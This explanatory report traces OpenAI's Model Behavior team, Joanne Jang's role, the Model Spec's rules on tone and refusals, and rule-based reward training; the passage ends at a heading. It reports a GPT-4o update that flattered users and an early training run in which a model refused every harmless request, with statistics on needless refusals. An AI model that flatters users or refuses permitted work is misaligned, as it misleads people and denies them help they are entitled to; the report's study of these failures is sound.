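# OpenAI's Model Behavior team: its origins, its mandate and its place in the company

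## What was OpenAI's Model Behavior team, and how did it begin?

Model Behavior was a small team at OpenAI that shaped how the company's language models deal with people: their tone, what they decline to do, and what they do when a user has given no particular instruction. Joanne Jang, a product manager by background, founded and led it. It was a separate team until August 2025, when OpenAI told staff in a memo that the team would become part of Post Training, a larger research group. Its starting date is not on record, but Jang had a job title in model behavior by July 2024, and OpenAI was recruiting for the team by name by March 2025. TechBriefly, citing TechCrunch's report on the memo, says the team worked on every OpenAI model since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

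### How OpenAI sets a chatbot's manner

Engineers first train a language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. The resulting base model encodes a great deal of knowledge but has no consistent manner. Given a question, it may answer or it may continue with five more questions, because questions often appear in lists. Post-training is the further training that turns this predictor into an assistant. The clearest public account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published on 2 May 2025 after withdrawing a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. It covers four places where staff can change how a model comes across: example answers, reward signals, the system prompt and the tests before release.

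Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the new model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. If the examples contain many apologies, the model will apologise a lot, so whoever writes or picks them is in effect making hundreds of small decisions about manners. The examples can't cover every conversation, so the model has to extend them to new cases. Jang (2025), in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, described model behavior as a mix of deliberate design decisions and how those decisions generalise, sometimes in unintended ways. Her example was that ChatGPT apologised more often than the company wanted.

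During training, the model writes responses to a prompt, each response gets a score, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The score draws on several reward signals: whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI stressed that the relative weight of the signals matters as well as the choice of signals.

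An example with invented numbers shows why. It treats the total as a weighted sum, though OpenAI has not published its formula. A flattering answer scores 0.9 for user approval and 0.4 for accuracy, while a blunt one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.3 on approval and 0.7 on accuracy, the blunt answer wins by 0.78 to 0.55. With the weights swapped, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.62, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though neither answer has changed.

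Reward signals can also encourage behavior that nobody intended. According to Code Pipelines' *OpenAI Tracks Down GPT-5.5 Goblins* (2026), OpenAI traced one model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to reward signals for a "Nerdy" personality, which had scored creature metaphors too highly.

The system prompt works differently because it leaves the trained model unchanged. It is a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation and that the user does not normally see. Staff can rewrite it in minutes, and the changes take effect almost at once. When OpenAI wanted to curb the flattering model in April 2025, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night. It began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A change to the system prompt can also cause problems just as quickly. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model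 designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the same update had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects."

Finally, tests before release determine which candidate model reaches the public. OpenAI listed several kinds. Staff run evaluations ("evals"), which are fixed sets of prompts with a way of scoring the answers, for mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and separate ones for safety. They give the new model to a small share of users in an A/B test and compare its ratings and usage with those of the current model. Testers also talk to the model at length, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". The company described these testers as "experienced model designers" who know the Model Spec thoroughly, and conceded that the work involves "judgment and taste". It did not name their team, but the description resembles the people Model Behavior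 was trying to hire that spring.

Tests also affect training, because a research group that compares candidate models on an eval will tend to keep the changes that raise the score. The person who writes the eval therefore has some say over the next model as well as the current release.

Of the four, Jang emphasised training the most. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, she attributed much of how "alive" a model feels to OpenAI's choices in post-training about which examples to reinforce, which tone to favour and where to set limits.

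### Jang's route to model behavior

Jang came to this work from product management, which involves deciding what a product should do and getting engineers, designers and researchers to build it. MIT Technology Review's *Joanne Jang*, a speaker biography from 2022, lists a bachelor's degree in applied mathematics and a master's in computer science, both from Stanford. Before OpenAI, she worked on language understanding at Google Assistant, focusing on "uncertainty modeling and conversational mechanics". Roughly, that means what an assistant should do when it isn't sure what someone meant, and how the turns of a conversation should go, which was useful preparation for deciding how ChatGPT talks.

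The only specific date for when Jang joined OpenAI comes from The Org's *Joanne Jang*, a profile in a third-party directory of company staff, which lists her as a product manager there from December 2021. Such a directory is weak evidence by itself, but the date fits with TechBriefly's coverage of the 2025 reorganisation, which put her time at the company at nearly four years.

Her work on DALL·E 2, OpenAI's early system for making images from written descriptions, is much better documented. OpenAI listed her in the project's credits under "Engineering, Design, Product, and Prototyping". Jang and Summers presented the system at an arts conference in *DALL·E 2, a new AI system that can create realistic images*, and the programme listed her as the system's product manager. According to MIT Technology Review, she was product lead, and her team was responsible for turning the research into a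 usable tool and building safeguards against misuse. OpenAI opened the system to a few trusted users first and widened access to a beta in July 2022; it soon had more than a million users. An image generator's safeguards consist largely of decisions about what it will refuse to draw, so before ChatGPT existed, Jang had already worked on both parts of the later job, making a model pleasant to use and deciding what it should refuse.

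The same credits list Mark Chen in a separate group, "Research Advancements". Chen later became OpenAI's chief research officer and wrote the August 2025 memo that moved Jang's team into Post Training.

She is also reported to have worked on the API (the service through which outside developers use OpenAI's models) and on ChatGPT's memory feature. Neither report is backed by evidence comparable to the DALL·E 2 credits, so both are best treated as unverified.

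Her later titles give a rough chronology. In a podcast listing from Women In Product, online by July 2024, she "leads product for model behavior at OpenAI". On 27 March 2025 the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that she "leads model behavior", without mentioning product. A few weeks later she was "Head of Model Behavior" in TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities for you to interact with*, an article about the questions she had answered on Reddit after the withdrawn update. In her June 2025 essay she wrote "I lead model behavior & policy at OpenAI". *Emotional Bonds with AI* (DeFord, 2025) had summarised that essay for a health technology audience by 17 June.

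These descriptions may well reflect a steady widening of Jang's remit, from the product side of an effort, to the whole effort, to the effort plus the rules for sensitive requests. But only the June wording is her own. The others come from a podcast, a blogger and a journalist, any of whom could have shortened or inflated a title. In August 2025, TIME (2025) still called her "Head of model behavior" in its list of influential people in AI, which makes it doubtful that "& policy" marked a formal promotion. The change from "leads product for" to "leads" is more informative. Technology companies commonly pair a product lead with separate research and engineering leads, so the 2024 phrase is consistent with somebody else running the research side.

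### When the team began

TechBriefly traces the team back furthest, saying it contributed to every model since GPT-4, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Read literally, this means the team existed by early 2023 or not long after. It could just as easily mean that Jang and a few colleagues were doing this work in 2023 and got a name and a headcount later, as many teams do. Nothing published in 2023 settles which reading is correct.

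The July 2024 podcast listing is the earliest firm evidence that Jang had a model behavior job at OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether there was a team at that point.

By 24 November 2024 the company was advertising for OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Model Behavior*, but the job doesn't much resemble Jang's later description of her work. OpenAI wanted someone to train models with RLHF and RLAIF (reinforcement learning in which the scores derive from human or AI feedback), improve their "creative intelligence", and invent new interfaces between people and AI. The job required Python, and experience with animation or canvas-style interfaces was a bonus. The advertisement doesn't mention refusals, defaults or Jang. On 18 April 2025 the company posted OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Personality and Model Behavior* (2025), for a "Personality & Model Behavior team" that did research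 on emotional intelligence and reasoning. A team of that name was still hiring in 2026, in OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* vacancy under the heading of post-training. These may all have been one group under changing names, or OpenAI may have had two groups with similar names, Jang's and a research team that had always been closer to post-training. The public evidence fits either explanation, so the November 2024 advertisement can't safely date her team.

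The first advertisement that clearly matches the team is OpenAI's *Product Manager, Model Behavior*, online by 31 March 2025, in which the company described the Model Behavior team as "responsible for how OpenAI's models behave". OpenAI must have founded the team earlier, since a team is established before the company advertises for its product manager. It probably did so between GPT-4's release and the end of 2024, but any narrower range would be a guess.

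### Who worked there

TechBriefly puts the team at "roughly 14 researchers". The figure comes from coverage of the August 2025 memo, so it describes the team at the end of its separate existence. OpenAI was recruiting for several kinds of role on the team during 2025, which suggests it had been smaller earlier, though departures could have offset the new hires.

Two of those vacancies best show what the members did. The product manager was to set priorities and a roadmap for model behavior, turn user research and community feedback into specific improvements, and devise measures of model quality that would work across a very large number of users. The job involved working with research, engineering, product design and policy. OpenAI asked for at least six years' experience, an interest in fields such as psychology, philosophy or human-computer interaction, and practice in "driving consensus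 and action in ambiguous spaces". The last requirement suggests that the job depended on persuading other teams.

The second vacancy, for a *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* in Model Behavior, appeared on a job board on 10 June 2025. OpenAI described the team as a "small team of expert tastemakers, designers, PMs [product managers], and researchers". The researcher's main task was to write evals "to guide the research organization", which the company justified with a slogan, "The model is the product, and the evals are the model." The new hire would also develop ways of overseeing models as they grew more capable, and would work with the groups responsible for alignment, training, data, reinforcement learning and post-training. Candidates needed experience with large machine-learning codebases and a public record of work on evals that major laboratories used. They also needed artistic,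 design or notable product experience, an odd requirement for a machine-learning researcher and probably the most distinctive one in either advertisement.

This is recruiting copy, and its claims are ambitious. OpenAI wrote in an undated version of the researcher job posting that the team "designs AGI and aligns our products to that vision". AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most intellectual work. That claim is better evidence of how the team wanted to appear to candidates than of how much authority it had. The lists of duties and partner groups are more reliable, because a new employee would soon notice if they were wrong.

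The team's mixed membership also makes the figure of 14 harder to interpret. OpenAI listed the researcher's job under Research, where *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* was still posted in August 2025. It listed the product manager's job under Product Management, at least in the version posted that November, *Product Manager, Model Behavior* (2025). In August it was also advertising for a full-stack engineer, someone who builds both the visible and the hidden parts of an application, in *Software Engineer, Model Behavior*. If 14 counts only people with research posts, it leaves out the product managers, probably the designers, and possibly Jang herself, and the whole team was somewhat larger. But journalists often call everyone in a research group a researcher, and in that case 14 is the full staff. Either way, the team was very small for products that, by OpenAI's own description,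 had hundreds of millions of users.

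## What did the team decide about ChatGPT's tone, refusals and defaults?

The fullest account of these decisions is the Model Spec, which illustrates OpenAI's guidance with good and bad replies. It carries the company's name, not the team's, but when OpenAI released a much longer version in February 2025, two members of the model behavior team, Jang and Laurentia Romaniuk, explained it in The Verge's *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics*. That article also mentions the team some weeks before the March job advertisements. Jang gave more of the reasoning in two essays and a Reddit question session, all from 2025.

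### The Model Spec

OpenAI published the first draft of the Model Spec on 8 May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) defined model behavior as the way models respond to users, "encompassing tone, personality, response length, and more", and divided the guidance into objectives, rules and defaults. The objectives were general aims to help the developer and the user, benefit humanity and reflect well on OpenAI. The rules were firm limits, such as obeying the law, protecting privacy and withholding information that would help someone do serious harm. The defaults covered the many cases that the rules left open. For example, the model was to assume good intentions and to ask a question when a request was unclear.

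That draft was about ten pages long. The version of 12 February 2025 was 63 pages by The Verge's count, and worked examples account for much of the extra length. OpenAI (2025) also gave every instruction in it a level of authority. Nobody outside the company can override a platform rule. Developers and users can switch off a default by asking explicitly, while context alone can override a guideline. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly waived the guideline against swearing. OpenAI's later *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that a user who wants a roast should generally get one, because the policy against abuse has a low level of authority, but that no user can authorize instructions for a bomb.

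OpenAI (2025) issued another version of the document on 11 April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values (faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care) and dropped most of the style rules.

Most of the detailed examples below date from 2025, but OpenAI's draft *Model Spec* (May 2024) shows that the company was already making the same kinds of decision a year earlier. The evidence for 2023 is indirect. OpenAI wrote in the draft that parts of the text came from documentation it had already used for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone at OpenAI was therefore writing this sort of guidance before May 2024, and probably in 2023, since ChatGPT had depended on that training method from its launch. But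 OpenAI didn't date the documentation or name its writers, so we can't tell from it whether Jang's team was doing this work in 2023.

### Tone

The main decision about tone was how warm the model should be. In February 2025 OpenAI asked for a model that was empathetic, kind, "rationally optimistic" and engaging, and its examples show that the model should share a user's pleasure without making up praise. When a user says they got into law school, the model should celebrate, and asking whether they feel ready for all that work counts as a violation. When a user complains of being bad at drawing faces, the model should agree that faces are hard and suggest exercises. Replying that the user is probably better than they think counts as a violation.

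Other examples deal with small irritations. The model should not tell a user who loves the state of Massachusetts that it is officially a commonwealth, say goodbye before the user does, or compliment the sense of style of someone who asked about the weather. OpenAI said this part of the guidance was still under active development.

The guidance on disagreement changed more between the two versions. The May 2024 draft included a default called "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Its example was a user who believes the Earth is flat. The model should mention the scientific consensus once and then, if the user insists, reply that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. OpenAI said it especially wanted feedback on this principle, with good reason, because a model that follows it will stop defending a plain fact as soon as a user insists otherwise.

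By February 2025 the company had put its guidance on the subject under the heading "Seek the truth together". The guidance listed the shape of the Earth among factual questions that the model should answer from the evidence. It also compared the model to a conscientious employee who doesn't say yes to everything "like a sycophant". The model may politely push back, but should respect the user's final decision. Jang told The Verge that users should not need carefully engineered prompts to stop the model from just agreeing with them.

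The Verge noted that the new Model Spec would not immediately change how ChatGPT behaved. Ten weeks later, on 25 April, OpenAI released a flattering GPT-4o update that Fortune described as directly in conflict with the Spec.

### Refusals

OpenAI had to decide which requests the model should refuse and how. It could not do this by topic, because the same facts can serve different purposes. In the May 2024 draft, OpenAI wanted the model to refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but to help a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. OpenAI accepted that a thief could pose as a shop owner, and classed this as human misuse to be dealt with under its usage policies.

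The February 2025 version went further. In OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company described the section called "Stay in bounds" as a complete list of its reasons for refusing, which makes an answer the rule and a refusal the exception. The section sorts content by how firm the limit is:

- **Prohibited:** only sexual content involving minors, which the model must never produce, even when a user supplies the text and wants it transformed.
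- **Restricted:** detailed instructions for serious harm, and private information about people. The model may translate or summarise such material if the user provides it, but may not add to it.
- **Sensitive:** erotica and gore, which the model may produce in a suitable context, such as medicine, history or fiction. OpenAI was also exploring a "grown-up mode" that many users had requested.

The model should also take into account what users say they intend. It should give the volume of a spherical bomb one metre in radius, because that is a school geometry problem, but not if the user adds that they want to buy enough explosives to fill it. But OpenAI told the model never to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. It gave no reason at that point, but a possible reason is that a dishonest user would lie and an honest one might well take offence.

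OpenAI did not want the model to lecture users. If asked for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without opening with the ethics of tobacco. If it does refuse a request, it should try to help in another way. For example, when someone wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the model should refuse but offer to help appeal the insurer's decision, and OpenAI marked a refusal without such an offer as a violation.

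### The image policy of March 2025

In the last week of March 2025, OpenAI added image generation to ChatGPT through GPT-4o. Jang explained the rules for refusing image requests in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, the essay that Willison discussed on 27 March. She summarized the change as a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm.

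Her example was a model that had refused requests such as "make this person's eyes look more Asian" and "make this person heavier". She blamed a lack of clear guidelines. A plausible mechanism, which she did not discuss, is that a model trained to refuse demeaning requests about race or weight will refuse any request that mentions them, unless its training also includes harmless cases. Jang objected that refusing to draw these features implied there was something offensive about having them.

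Under the new policy, staff who felt uneasy about a kind of request had to ask whether the unease came from their own opinions and preferences or from potential real-world harm. Only potential harm was a reason to refuse. Jang did not apply this test to her example step by step, but doing so is straightforward. A user who wants a portrait to look more like a relative, or who is designing a character, harms nobody with the edit. A user who wants to mock a classmate does cause harm, but could mock them just as cruelly by adding a bigger nose or a silly hat. Banning the edit would therefore block harmless uses while doing little to prevent the mockery.

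Jang also defended accepting some risk. After launching a product, OpenAI's staff kept discovering that people used it in ways nobody at the company had imagined. When a company forbids something out of caution, nobody sees the good uses it prevented. Colleagues would ask whether ChatGPT really needed to be better at memes when people could use memes to hurt each other. Jang thought the question was badly framed, because it meant every small pleasure had to be justified against a hypothetical worst case.

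The launch policy applied this reasoning unevenly. OpenAI did not want to decide which public figures were important enough to protect, so it created an opt-out list open to anyone the model could depict. This treats a president and a minor singer alike, but people have to find out that the list exists and opt out themselves. In a comment on the essay, a reader asked how opting out would work for people who are not famous.

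On hate symbols, Jang rejected a complete ban on swastikas because they also appear in educational and cultural settings. OpenAI was instead "iterating on technical methods" for recognising and refusing harmful uses. This is the weakest part of the policy as she described it, because it depends on a system that can tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, and by her account that system was unfinished on launch day.

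Whenever a decision involved people under 18, by contrast, OpenAI chose the stronger protection, and Jang did not ask for proof of harm first.

Jang herself acknowledged that people might say OpenAI was "lowering its safety standards". She did not dispute that the policies were more permissive, but she replied that the charge did not do justice to the team's research and debate or to its care for users. She also quoted her colleague Jason Kwon's remark that "the safest model is the one that refuses everything", which is not what models are for. The remark is a fair answer to anyone who treats each refusal as a gain in safety. The appeal to the team's care is weaker, because careful people can still set a limit in the wrong place, and she gave no figures on how often the old rules had blocked harmless requests or how much abuse the new ones allowed. Willison found the relaxation reassuring.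 He recalled a time when a single laboratory had the only models worth using and seemed to be pushing San Francisco's values on the whole world.

### Defaults and the question of consciousness

OpenAI wrote down defaults for choices that a user's request leaves open, such as whether to explain code or just supply it, and let people change them. It conceded that a model could in theory work out these choices from general principles, but thought this impractical in the middle of a conversation and hard for users to predict.

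That freedom can mislead users on political questions. By default, the model should set out the main positions on a question such as euthanasia without taking a side, though it should state plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Developers may turn this neutrality off. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has told the model to oppose affirmative action, and it answers a firm "No" when a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action. The company acknowledged that the user might not know that a developer had changed the default, but it allowed the practice and relied on its usage policies to address deliberate deception.

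Personality was harder to settle, because it affects every user in every conversation. According to TechRadar, shortly after OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, Jang told Reddit users that the team was looking for a default personality that everybody might find palatable, but added that this was "not feasible but we need to get somewhere". The team was also working on preset personalities, since people would find a short description easier to grasp than "30 sliders on traits". TechRadar reported nothing from her on refusals.

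OpenAI took the same position in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, arguing that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. It acted on the idea after the team had merged into Post Training. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, Simo announced presets that included professional, friendly and candid in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*.

Jang's fullest explanation of a default concerns what ChatGPT should imply about itself. In her June 2025 essay, *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, she wanted it to be warm and thoughtful without seeking an emotional bond with the user. OpenAI would not give it a fictional past, romantic interests, a fear of death or a drive to preserve itself, because these would encourage confusion and unhealthy dependence. It could still answer "I'm doing well" when asked how it was, because that is ordinary small talk and constant reminders that it is only a language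 model become tiresome.

The Model Spec of February 2025 has a matching example, in which a user feels sad and asks how the model is. OpenAI approved of a reply that the model was "chugging along as always" and wanted to hear about the user. It rejected a joke about cosmic rays getting the model down because the model would be pretending to have feelings, and a flat denial of feelings because it would sound unnatural. OpenAI did not apply this distinction strictly, since the same document allowed a model asked about its feelings to reply that it "loves humanity", which is hard to reconcile with a rule against pretending to have any.

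Eric Hal Schwartz's TechRadar article *OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality* criticised Jang's essay as too detached. Schwartz pointed out that people were already falling in love with chatbots and using them in place of human company. He wanted immediate safeguards: a system that notices heavy dependence and suggests a break, and compulsory reminders during romantic role-play that the user is talking to a machine. Jang had partly addressed these concerns in her essay by promising more evaluations of emotional impact, more social research and changes to the Model Spec in the following months. The two disagreed about reminders, which Schwartz thought awkward but sometimes necessary. His argument is stronger for users who are already dependent, because research due in some months does nothing for them now. But some of Jang's readers had the opposite objection.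 One, who signed as Starling, told her that adults understood these relationships perfectly well and that OpenAI should stop interfering.

The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered* discussed the essay alongside a leaked strategy paper in which, according to The Decoder, OpenAI treated human interaction as a long-term competitor to its product. That commercial view fits awkwardly with a chatbot that is not supposed to seek attachment.

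Jang separated two questions about consciousness that people tend to confuse. The first is whether a model is conscious, which she considered scientifically unresolvable without clear tests that a theory could fail. The second is how conscious it seems to its users, which social scientists can study and which she thought mattered more for users' wellbeing. She added that a model deliberately shaped to appear conscious might pass virtually any test. If so, a model's answer when asked whether it is conscious is very poor evidence either way, and what it should say is a design decision. OpenAI chose to have the model acknowledge that the question is complex, explain that no definition or test is generally accepted, and invite discussion. Jang admitted that this could sound evasive, but called it the most responsible answer available.

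She also admitted, in a parenthesis, that the models often just answered "no".

She did not explain why. Earlier training may be responsible, because a model that has learned from many examples to deny having feelings could easily start denying consciousness too. Whatever the cause, users were not getting the behavior that the team had chosen and the company had published. In May 2024 OpenAI intended the Model Spec mainly as guidance for the researchers and trainers who produce training data, and was still exploring whether models could learn from the text directly. The team's decisions therefore took effect only through post-training, which could distort them.

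OpenAI tried to measure the gap. For the February 2025 version, it assembled difficult prompts for each principle, generated with help from models and reviewed by experts, and used them to compare its current system with its best one from May 2024. OpenAI reported a significant improvement and attributed most of it to better training, but said some might come from policy changes. Policy changes matter because a company can raise a compliance score by rewriting a rule to fit what its model already does. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on how well models follow their developers' published guidelines, still called the gaps significant and gave the April update as an example. In February 2025 OpenAI had written that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Constantin quoted the same words from the company's October 2026 announcement.

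## How did the team work with product, safety and post-training before 2025?

Because the team's decisions reached users only through training, Jang needed people in other groups to carry them out. OpenAI's papers and credits from 2023 and 2024 show that safety and policy staff wrote the rules for risky requests, and that post-training researchers turned guidance into example answers and reward signals. Product staff presumably passed on users' complaints and the needs of each launch, but this is an inference from what product managers usually do and from OpenAI's 2025 job advertisements. No source gives Model Behavior's reporting line in these years. Jang may have reported to a head of product, a head of research, or each at different times.

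### How OpenAI credited the work

OpenAI listed its contributors in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) and a web page for o1, its first reasoning model. All three lists have headings for safety, but none has one for model behavior. The four people most relevant here are Jang; John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on post-training; Andrea Vallone, who worked on safety policy; and Jason Wolfe, a researcher.

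| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang | Product co-lead, under Deployment | Core contributor, under Language and Multimodal | Not listed |
| Schulman | Overall lead, Reinforcement Learning & Alignment | Co-lead of the post-training organization | Not listed |
| Vallone | Detection and refusals policy lead, under Deployment | Core contributor, under Preparedness, Safety, Policy | Safety Research |
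| Wolfe | Not yet at OpenAI | Core contributor, under Language | Not listed |

The GPT-4 credits are the most informative because they give job descriptions. Jang shared the product lead role with Angela Jiang. The credits list the refusals researchers separately under Reinforcement Learning & Alignment, with Johannes Heidecke and Chong Zhang as co-leads, and Jang is not among them. Vallone's policy job is listed under Deployment, but OpenAI also credited her among the researchers who worked on model safety, so at least one person who wrote rules about refusals worked closely with the people who trained the model to follow them.

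The same credits list Liam Fedus as "Data flywheel lead." A data flywheel usually means feeding data from a product's users back into the next round of training. If OpenAI used the term that way, researchers could learn what users liked without depending on product managers.

Jang's move from Deployment to Language in the GPT-4o credits is weak evidence of a step towards research. It may reflect only a change of layout, since OpenAI dropped the product heading that year and put well over a hundred people under Language without describing their jobs. Her absence from the o1 credits is also weak evidence about her role, because OpenAI listed researchers, safety staff, managers and executives there but no product staff.

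The credits therefore only partly support TechBriefly's statement that the team worked on every model since GPT-4. Jang clearly worked on GPT-4, but the credits don't show that she had a team in 2023 or that the team worked on o1.

### Who wrote the Model Spec

Wolfe gave the best account of the document's origin in the OpenAI Podcast's *Inside the Model Spec* (2026). He said Jang and Schulman decided to start the project in 2024 and wanted from the beginning to publish the result. He joined them very soon afterwards and helped write the original version, but he did not say who wrote which parts. He was speaking two years later about work he had shared in, but his account is easier to believe because he gave most of the credit for starting the project to others.

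He had reached a similar idea on his own. While working on conversational AI at another company, he prepared a talk for his job application to OpenAI, arguing that models would eventually learn from something like an employee handbook. He criticized reinforcement learning from human feedback because nobody can easily look at thousands of human ratings and tell what a model will learn from them. If the company changes a policy, it may have to collect the ratings again. A written document is easier to read and amend.

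Wolfe also called Jang "head of Model Behavior at the time". That would mean she led the team by May 2024, slightly before the podcast listing of that July, although he may have been using her later title. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, a commentary on the first draft, placed her on the product team and called Schulman the post-training lead. So the draft seems to have started as a joint project between someone from product and the head of the group that would have to train the models on it. Schulman's group was probably the most useful partner available to a small team that did no training of its own.

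When OpenAI released the longer version in February 2025, Jang publicly thanked Wolfe, Laurentia Romaniuk, Rodrigo Perez and Vallone. Romaniuk was on Jang's own team, and Vallone came from safety. Wolfe was on the Alignment team by March 2026, but his group in February 2025 is less certain, and Perez's is unclear. Neither Romaniuk nor Perez appears in the credits for GPT-4o or o1. The thanks show that Jang regarded the document as shared work and counted safety staff among its makers, but they don't show who settled disagreements.

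Writing the document also gave Jang and her colleagues less control than it might seem. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes much of the writing as "translation", in which the writers make existing work on behavior, safety and policy simpler and more consistent. Dozens of people had contributed text by then, and staff from many departments approved the final changes. The ten-page draft of 2024 may have had far fewer contributors, but it already drew on older training documentation, so writing it also involved some translation.

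Wolfe also said on the OpenAI Podcast that researchers often change how they train the model first, and the Spec's writers then check that it still describes what the company intends. One exception is deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI uses mainly for reasoning models, in which the model learns the text of certain policies and reasons about them before answering. Some of those policies come directly from the Spec. In May 2024, OpenAI had not yet used the Spec in its published form for training. Any influence Jang's team had on the models before then came through older documents or conversations with the people who trained them.

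### How a rule about refusals became training

In 2024, OpenAI published a detailed example of this work, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), which describes a way to turn written rules about refusals into a reward signal. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used such rewards since the launch of GPT-4, so safety researchers were already using written rules in training more than a year before the Model Spec appeared.

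The method starts from two documents. A content policy defines which requests count as unsafe, and a behavior policy gives the right kind of response to each category. There are three kinds:

- **Hard refusal:** a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, for example when someone asks for malware.
- **Soft refusal:** a more sympathetic reply that acknowledges the user's emotional state but still declines, for example when someone asks for methods of self-harm.
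- **Comply:** a full answer. This covers ordinary requests and also harmless ones close to the line, such as classifying a hateful text or summarising its history.

The researchers then broke each kind of response into propositions, which are statements that are true or false of an answer. Examples are "contains a short apology", "criticises the user's request or values" and "answers at least part of the request". Rules rank the combinations of propositions. For a malware request, a short apology with a clear refusal ranks highest, a refusal that scolds the user ranks lower, and an answer containing the requested code ranks last.

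A second language model, the grader, reads the prompt and the answer and judges one proposition at a time by replying yes or no. The researchers used the probability it gave to "yes" as a number between 0 and 1. They asked these narrow questions because models judge them more accurately than they judge an answer against a whole policy. The largest grader they tested was right about 94% of the time on answers they had labelled by hand, compared with about 44% for the smallest.

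The scores then go into a weighted sum:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is a score derived from the grader's judgments, and each w is the weight on that score. The helpfulness reward comes from a separate model trained on people's preferences among answers to harmless requests. To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers of known quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these were one ideal refusal, two clumsy ones and one answer with the forbidden content. They then adjusted the weights by computer, penalising any pair in which the better answer did not score at least one point higher. This takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights. The researchers then trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning to earn a high total reward.

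They compared the result with two other models, one trained only to be helpful and one trained with safety ratings from human annotators. Human evaluators, who could not see which model had produced which answer, gave these results:

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
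| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean, a kind of average that drops sharply if either percentage is low. The lead over the helpfulness-only model is small, and the test had only 70 prompts that called for a hard refusal. The safety gain is much clearer on 790 unsafe prompts taken from real conversations, where an automatic check passed 69% of the helpfulness-only model's answers and 96% of those from the model with rule-based rewards. The model trained on human ratings did better still, at nearly 100%, but it also made far more needless refusals than the model with rule-based rewards. F1 treats safety and avoiding needless refusals as equally important, which is a policy judgment, and a company more worried about harmful answers could choose human ratings based on the same results.

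The work also shows how a sensible instruction can go wrong when it is turned into training data. In an early run with human ratings, the model refused every harmless request in the evaluation, although nobody had written a rule requiring this. The annotators had rated too few needless refusals as bad answers, so the reward model, which learns to predict human ratings, gave refusals almost the same score as helpful replies. The faulty ratings were part of a safety set that made up about 1% of the reward model's data. In another experiment, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country.

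### Who owned the style of refusals?

None of the paper's ten authors is known to have belonged to Model Behavior. Jang, Wolfe, Romaniuk and Perez are neither authors nor among the colleagues thanked. The authors include Vallone, Schulman, Heidecke, who had led refusals work on GPT-4, and Lilian Weng, who had led applied research on it. Vallone was due to present the method with Alec Helyar at an OpenAI event in September 2024, so she was involved in explaining the training as well as in policy.

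This suggests that safety researchers controlled refusal style in practice, at least for risky requests. Besides danger, the propositions cover whether the model apologises, scolds or sounds sympathetic. Jang's team might have been expected to handle these matters of tone. But Mu and colleagues assumed that the "relevant stakeholders" had already agreed on the policies. Jang could have been one of those stakeholders, in which case her influence came before the training began.

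In the May 2024 draft of the Model Spec, the ideal reply to someone who wants to get away with shoplifting is "I can't help with that", with no apology, while the ideal hard refusal in the safety research includes an apology. The difference is small, but it suggests that the two groups were not simply copying each other's text or following a single style guide. OpenAI did suggest that rule-based rewards could enforce parts of the Spec, and presented giving a model a particular personality as a possible further use.

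OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager*, an undated job advertisement that was online in August 2025, places the Model Policy team in Safety Systems, the company's main safety organization, and describes its work as aligning "model behavior with desired human values and norms". The manager would decide what counts as unsafe, write rules for how the model should respond, and set priorities for safety work on new launches. The job was "embedded in our research teams" and directly informed training. As advertised, it overlaps heavily with Jang's job, especially since she described herself in June 2025 as leading "model behavior & policy". Most likely, Model Policy handled dangerous or sensitive subjects, Model Behavior handled ordinary conversation and the model's overall character, and the Spec covered both. OpenAI has not published such a division, and the advertisement may not describe the arrangement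 in 2023 or 2024.

### Memory as a shared project

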